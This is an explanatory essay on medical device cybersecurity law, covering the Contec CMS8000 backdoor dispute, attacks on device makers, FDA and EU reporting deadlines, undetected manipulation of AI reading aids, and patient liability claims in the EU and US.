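An outside researcher had reported a flaw in the monitor to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). While checking Contec's repair, the agency's own team found something worse, which it described in CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025). All three software versions it examined contained a fixed internet address registered to a university. A routine in the software worked like this:

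1. It switched on the monitor's network connection, even if that had been off.
2. It connected to a shared folder at the university's address.
3. If the folder contained a file called "monitor", it copied everything there into the monitor's own program folder and overwrote the existing files.

The routine didn't check where the files came from or record what it had replaced, so whoever controlled the address could have taken over the monitor. The monitor also tried to send patient data to the same address each time it started. CISA tested this with made-up patient data on a simulated network, and the data began streaming immediately. On the real internet, the team saw the monitor try to reach the university but saw no reply.

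Contec's first attempts at a repair failed. In a December 2024 version, the company deleted the line of code that switched on the network at startup, but the hidden routine still switched it on.

The agencies disclosed the vulnerabilities on 30 January 2025. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) told hospitals that relied on remote monitoring to unplug the device and stop using it. Others could keep using it at the bedside if they unplugged the network cable and turned off any wireless connection. The FDA warned that someone could attack all the vulnerable monitors on a network at once, though it knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths. In July 2025 it announced a patch from Contec that removes networking altogether, which stops the monitor from sending data to outsiders but also to the nurses' station.

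### Backdoor or careless design?

The security company Claroty disputed the word "backdoor". Its paper *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* reports that Contec printed the address in its manuals and told hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer. In a hospital that followed the manual, the data would go to that computer. But Contec chose a public internet address when it should have used one reserved for private networks, so if a hospital set up its network differently, the monitor would look for the address on the internet.

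Claroty also found no server offering files at the address, and could start the update routine only by pressing a button on the monitor as it booted. CISA had considered an update mechanism "very unlikely" because the routine had no integrity checks or version tracking, but a careless programmer could also have left these out.

Claroty's explanation seems more likely, since someone planting a secret channel would probably not print its address in the manual. But it doesn't fully rebut the FDA, which defines a backdoor as hidden functionality that users are not told about and that can let someone bypass security controls. This definition doesn't mention intent. Claroty says the manuals give the address, but doesn't say they warn users that the monitor would overwrite its own programs with whatever it found there.

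The two sides largely agree on the danger. At a 2022 conference, Claroty's researchers had already impersonated the address, taken control of a monitor and faked a patient's vital signs. They still argue that how urgently a hospital should act depends on intent. It would need to act immediately if a foreign power were collecting patient data, but if the design is merely bad, it can block the addresses at its firewall and replace the monitors later. This advice is sensible for a hospital with a capable IT department, and it may keep central monitoring working. The FDA's simpler advice to unplug also works for a patient at home.

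The FDA didn't need to settle whether the weakness was deliberate, because its powers depend mainly on whether a device is dangerous or breaks the rules. EU authorities can likewise restrict or recall a device that presents an unacceptable risk, mainly without regard to intent. This is a good approach because intent is very hard to prove from code, since anyone planting a backdoor would try to make it look like a mistake.

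Politicians cared much more about intent. Florida's attorney general issued subpoenas to Contec and its reseller Epsimed in June 2025, alleging that Contec had "concealed serious security problems". His announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Issues Subpoenas to Companies Selling Medical Devices* (2025), describes an investigation under consumer protection law, not a lawsuit. It also alleges that the monitors were never "FDA-approved". According to the FDA's notice, the agency had authorised them for wired use, so the allegation may rest partly on the difference between approval and clearance.

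The federal government had not banned the monitors at the time, according to *State AGs May Extend Their Reach To Natl Security Concerns*. The governor of Texas later ordered an audit of Chinese-made devices, citing the federal warnings, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas Governor orders cybersecurity audit of Chinese medical devices*. In August 2026, Senator Rick Scott called for a ban on buying such devices with federal healthcare funds, according to IANS's *US Senator calls for ban on federal healthcare funds* (2026). A ban by country of origin would have removed the CMS8000, but not an equally careless design from the United States or Germany.

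### Attacks on the manufacturers

The largest incidents of 2026 affected device makers' offices and factories but not the devices themselves. MedTech Dive had counted nine affected companies by 21 August, and at least two more were hit within weeks, according to the Thai news site Post Today (2026).

On 11 March, someone used a legitimate device management tool to wipe laptops, phones and virtual servers at Stryker, which makes implants and surgical equipment (letter to customers, Stryker, 2026). A pro-Iranian group called Handala claimed responsibility, but this was unconfirmed when Bloomberg published *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026). Stryker's products kept working, but hospitals had to reschedule some operations because implants made for individual patients arrived late, according to Stryker's *Customer Updates*.

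Boston Scientific, which makes pacemakers and other heart devices, suffered a similar attack on 25 August. Plants and distribution centres shut down, and *Boston Scientific fully restores operations after cyberattack* (Zipp, 2026) reports that the company needed about two weeks to restore manufacturing and shipping. Implanted devices and existing remote monitoring were unaffected, but new patients temporarily couldn't activate remote monitoring, according to the American Hospital Association.

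In March, an intruder used an employee's phished account to get into business applications at Intuitive, which makes surgical robots. Post Today reports that the robots were unaffected because they run on a separate network. If a maker of AI-enabled devices stored its training data or signed its updates on the same network as its email, an attacker with a phished password could reach every hospital that uses the device.

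Device law has few rules for such attacks as long as the devices work. Since January 2025, the MDR has required manufacturers to warn of supply interruptions that could seriously harm patients, normally six months ahead, but a hacked company can only report an interruption after it has happened. In the EU, the main duty to report these attacks comes from the NIS2 Directive.

### Deadlines after a weakness or an injury

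The FDA's 2016 guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, classifies the risk from a vulnerability as controlled or uncontrolled. The risk is controlled if the remaining danger to patients is acceptably low, for instance because another safeguard blocks the attack. The manufacturer can then fix the flaw in a routine update and usually doesn't have to report it. If the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer must normally report the fix to the FDA as a correction.

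The FDA doesn't intend to enforce that reporting duty if the manufacturer knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the flaw, warns customers and offers interim protection within 30 days, distributes a fix within 60 days, and belongs to an organisation that shares information about threats. A manufacturer that takes 90 days to distribute a fix loses the exemption, but doesn't break the law by being late. In Contec's case, the FDA announced the patch 153 days after its public warning. For newer devices, section 524B makes timely patches a legal duty, but doesn't set a number of days.

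These deadlines apply alongside the older ones for injuries:

| What happened | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US: uncontrolled vulnerability | Manufacturer warns customers, then distributes a fix | 30 days, then 60 days from learning of it (guidance) |
| US: correction or recall to reduce a health risk | Manufacturer reports to the FDA | 10 working days from starting it |
| US: device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Manufacturer reports to the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
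| US: the same, at a hospital | Hospital reports deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| EU: serious incident (MDR Article 87) | Manufacturer reports to the national authority | 15 days |
| EU: death or unexpected serious deterioration | The same | 10 days |
| EU: serious threat to public health | The same | 2 days |
| EU: significant cyber incident (NIS2) | Manufacturer or hospital alerts the national authority | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for details |

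Under Article 87, serious incidents include near misses that might have led to death or serious harm. A manufacturer that isn't sure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway. EU manufacturers must also report field safety corrective actions, such as a recall or an urgent software update, normally before starting them.

In both systems, manufacturers start most recalls. The FDA can order a recall if a device would probably cause serious injury or death. It rarely needs to, because a company that refused would be selling a device the agency had publicly called dangerous.

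### Would anyone recognise a manipulated diagnosis?

In most cases, an attack that harms a patient would probably not be recognised as an attack. Suppose an attacker hides a tumour from an X-ray reading aid, and the radiologist misses it too. A year later, another doctor finds the tumour at a late stage. The obvious explanation is that the first reading was an ordinary mistake, since radiologists and models both miss tumours even when there is no attack.

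Counting missed tumours wouldn't reveal the attack either. Suppose the aid is supposed to find 95% of tumours, and a hospital takes 200 scans a day, one in a hundred of which shows a tumour. The aid would then miss about 37 of the 730 tumours scanned each year. By chance alone, this figure typically varies by about six from year to year (√(730 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 5.9). If an attacker hid ten more, the total would be about 47, but a total that high would also occur by chance in roughly one year in twenty. The MDR requires manufacturers to report significant increases in less serious incidents, but an increase this small at one hospital wouldn't stand out.

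The legal definitions may also let some attacks go unreported. The MDR defines an incident as, among other things, a malfunction or a deterioration in a device's performance. If the aid correctly reads a scan that someone has forged, as in the experiment by Mirsky and colleagues, it hasn't malfunctioned. The manufacturer could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report. The hospital might have to report the intrusion under NIS2, but only if it discovered it.

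The AI Act adds little here. It also requires serious incidents to be reported, but for medical devices this duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, while the MDR governs the reporting of injuries.

With little extra work, a hospital could improve its chances of detecting an attack. If its scanners stored the digital fingerprints that Finlayson and colleagues suggest, staff could compare them with the archived scans whenever they reviewed a missed tumour. In the example, that would mean fewer than 50 checks a year. These checks would reveal altered scans but not a poisoned model. Without them, the reporting systems will mostly receive reports of attacks that stop a device from working.

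### Devices that nobody can repair

Some devices can't be fixed. In 2019, Medtronic recalled older MiniMed insulin pumps because someone nearby could have changed the dose by radio. The company couldn't adequately update the pumps, so it offered patients newer ones. It had identified about 4,000 US patients who might be using an affected pump. Replacing a few thousand pumps is manageable, but a hospital may not have the budget to replace a vulnerable CT scanner.

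Installing a patch can carry risks too. When Abbott released new software for about 465,000 pacemakers in the US in 2017, each patient had to visit a clinic to get it, and there was a very small chance that the update would disable the pacemaker. Doctors and patients had to weigh this against the risk of an attack, although none had been reported.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which regulators coordinate their rules, defines a legacy device as one that nobody can reasonably protect against current threats. Age alone therefore doesn't make a device legacy, and even a new device can be one if its design is bad enough. Regulators expect manufacturers to announce early when support will end, so that hospitals can plan. Once support ends, hospitals usually isolate the device on its own part of the network or disconnect it.

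Isolation works well for an X-ray machine that only needs to send images to one archive. It works less well for an AI-enabled device that sends scans to the manufacturer's cloud, because the device can't do its job offline. A weakness in the model is even harder to contain, because the attack can arrive in the scan itself. If retraining doesn't help, the remaining options are to restrict which images the model receives, have a person check its answers, or switch the model off.

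### Enforcement through fraud law

US authorities have also pursued poor security as fraud. In July 2025, the gene sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, a law against cheating the federal government. The Department of Justice alleged that from 2016 to 2023 Illumina sold federal agencies sequencing systems with cybersecurity vulnerabilities, lacked an adequate security programme, and falsely claimed that its software met recognised security standards. Illumina did not admit liability. A former Illumina manager started the case and received $1.9 million of the settlement.

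The government argued that the claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had hacked a sequencer, and it didn't need to show that a patient had been injured. The law requires the company to have acted "knowingly", but that includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't protect itself by avoiding its own security reports.

This helps when attacks go undetected, because an employee can reveal a weakness that no hospital would notice. It works only when federal money is involved and the company has misrepresented its security, so a manufacturer that openly admitted to weak protection would be much harder to pursue. The amount was also small for a company with annual revenue of more than $4 billion.

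### A patient injured by a hacked robot

None of these measures compensates a patient. In *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures*, Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja (2022) examined what would happen if an attack on a surgical robot injured a patient in Denmark. They assumed nobody could identify the attacker, which is common with cyberattacks. If the attacker were known, the case would become a criminal prosecution and a claim against the attacker.

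The attacks considered include altering a surgeon's commands to a robot, taking control of the robot and reprogramming it. Experiments on a research robot had already shown that the first two were possible. A patient harmed this way could sue for damages or apply to Denmark's public compensation scheme.

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja conclude that Danish law deals with such attacks adequately, for three reasons. The law is flexible. It makes very little distinction between accidents and attacks, and applies according to the harm to the patient. And if the patient chooses the public scheme, the manufacturer is no longer a party to the case, so the patient doesn't have to fight a large company over source code. The scheme covers injuries caused by the failure of medical equipment, and the patient doesn't have to prove fault.

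They also find that the MDR implicitly covers both safety and security. They say it gives patients special rights and gives regulators "immense powers" that could affect later lawsuits. For example, manufacturers must have enough financial cover for possible claims, and an authority that believes a device has injured someone must, on request, help that person obtain the relevant documents.

This legal analysis is convincing for Denmark, although no court has decided such a case. It is harder to apply to countries where patients have to sue. Leaving the manufacturer out also gives it less financial reason to secure the next robot if taxpayers cover the damage and don't recover the money. Patients also still have to recognise that something went wrong. A robot arm that jumps during surgery is obviously an equipment failure, but a patient whose tumour a hacked reading aid missed may never learn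 that they have a claim.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

If a patient sues in the EU, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers devices sold earlier, so courts will use both for years. Under both, the patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

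| Question | Directive of 1985 | Revised directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software sold on its own a product? | Disputed | Yes, including AI systems |
| Does cybersecurity affect whether a product is defective? | Not mentioned | Yes, courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements |
| Does a hacker's involvement reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient? | No, if the product was also defective | No, and the recitals explicitly mention hackers who exploit a vulnerability |
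| What if the defect arises after sale? | The manufacturer is usually not liable | It can be liable for software, updates or missing safety updates within its control |
| Who has to prove the defect? | The patient | The patient, but courts can order disclosure and sometimes presume a defect |

The rule on hackers helps patients only if the device was defective. A successful attack doesn't prove a defect by itself, because the test is whether the device was as safe as people are entitled to expect. A surgical robot that accepts commands from anyone on the network would almost certainly be defective, but one that a foreign intelligence service took months to break into might not be.

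The test is harder to apply to a model that an altered scan can fool, since every known image classifier has this weakness to some degree. The patient's best argument may be that the device broke product safety law, because a court must presume a defect if the device violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. Until Article 15 of the AI Act applies to devices in August 2028, the patient would have to rely on the MDR's general wording about risk and information security. The delay therefore affects compensation as well as prevention. After that date, the patient could cite an explicit requirement on manipulated inputs, unless the device is exempt from Article 15.

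Manufacturers still have a state-of-the-art defence, but it differs from the benchmark in the MDR. A manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It isn't enough that competitors had the same problem or that no remedy existed. Given the published attacks, a manufacturer selling an image classifier in 2027 could hardly argue that the general weakness was undiscoverable. The defence would work better for a new type of attack. Even then, knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance through updates, counts against the defence. Member states can also keep existing national rules that exclude it.

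Product liability may also cover models that hospitals build. In 2001, the EU's Court of Justice held that a hospital can be liable for a product it makes and uses itself, even if taxpayers fund the treatment. In that case, a Danish public hospital had prepared a defective fluid that ruined a donated kidney. The revised directive's definition of a manufacturer also includes someone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital that trains its own reading aid can avoid a notified body and Article 15, but probably not this liability.

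The directive doesn't cover a hospital that merely uses a commercial device badly, for example by connecting it to an unprotected network. A patient harmed this way would have to prove the hospital's fault under national law. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI and by presuming that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

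### Why some US patients can't sue

In the US, injured patients usually sue under state law, but a federal statute stops states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst inside a patient, the Supreme Court held that the statute bars most claims over the safety of devices with premarket approval. The FDA had examined the catheter's safety in detail, so a jury could not demand a different design.

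The rule is different for devices cleared through a 510(k). In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a pacemaker cleared this way because the FDA had only compared it with an earlier device. Patients with the highest-risk devices therefore often have the least access to the courts. Someone injured through a hacked insulin system with premarket approval might have no claim, while someone injured through an X-ray reading aid could sue. Nearly all AI-enabled devices in the US have a 510(k), and so do the da Vinci robots.

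One argument for the rule in *Riegel* is that the FDA weighs a design's benefits for all patients, whereas a jury sees only the patient the device injured. This argument is less persuasive for cyberattacks, because a review from 2018 can't have considered an attack invented in 2026.

A patient with an approved device can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty. Failing to issue the patches that section 524B requires might qualify, but this is largely untested. The patient would also have to persuade the court that the manufacturer should be liable for harm caused by a stranger's crime. In many states this depends on whether the crime was foreseeable, and the manufacturer's threat model could be the patient's best evidence that it was.
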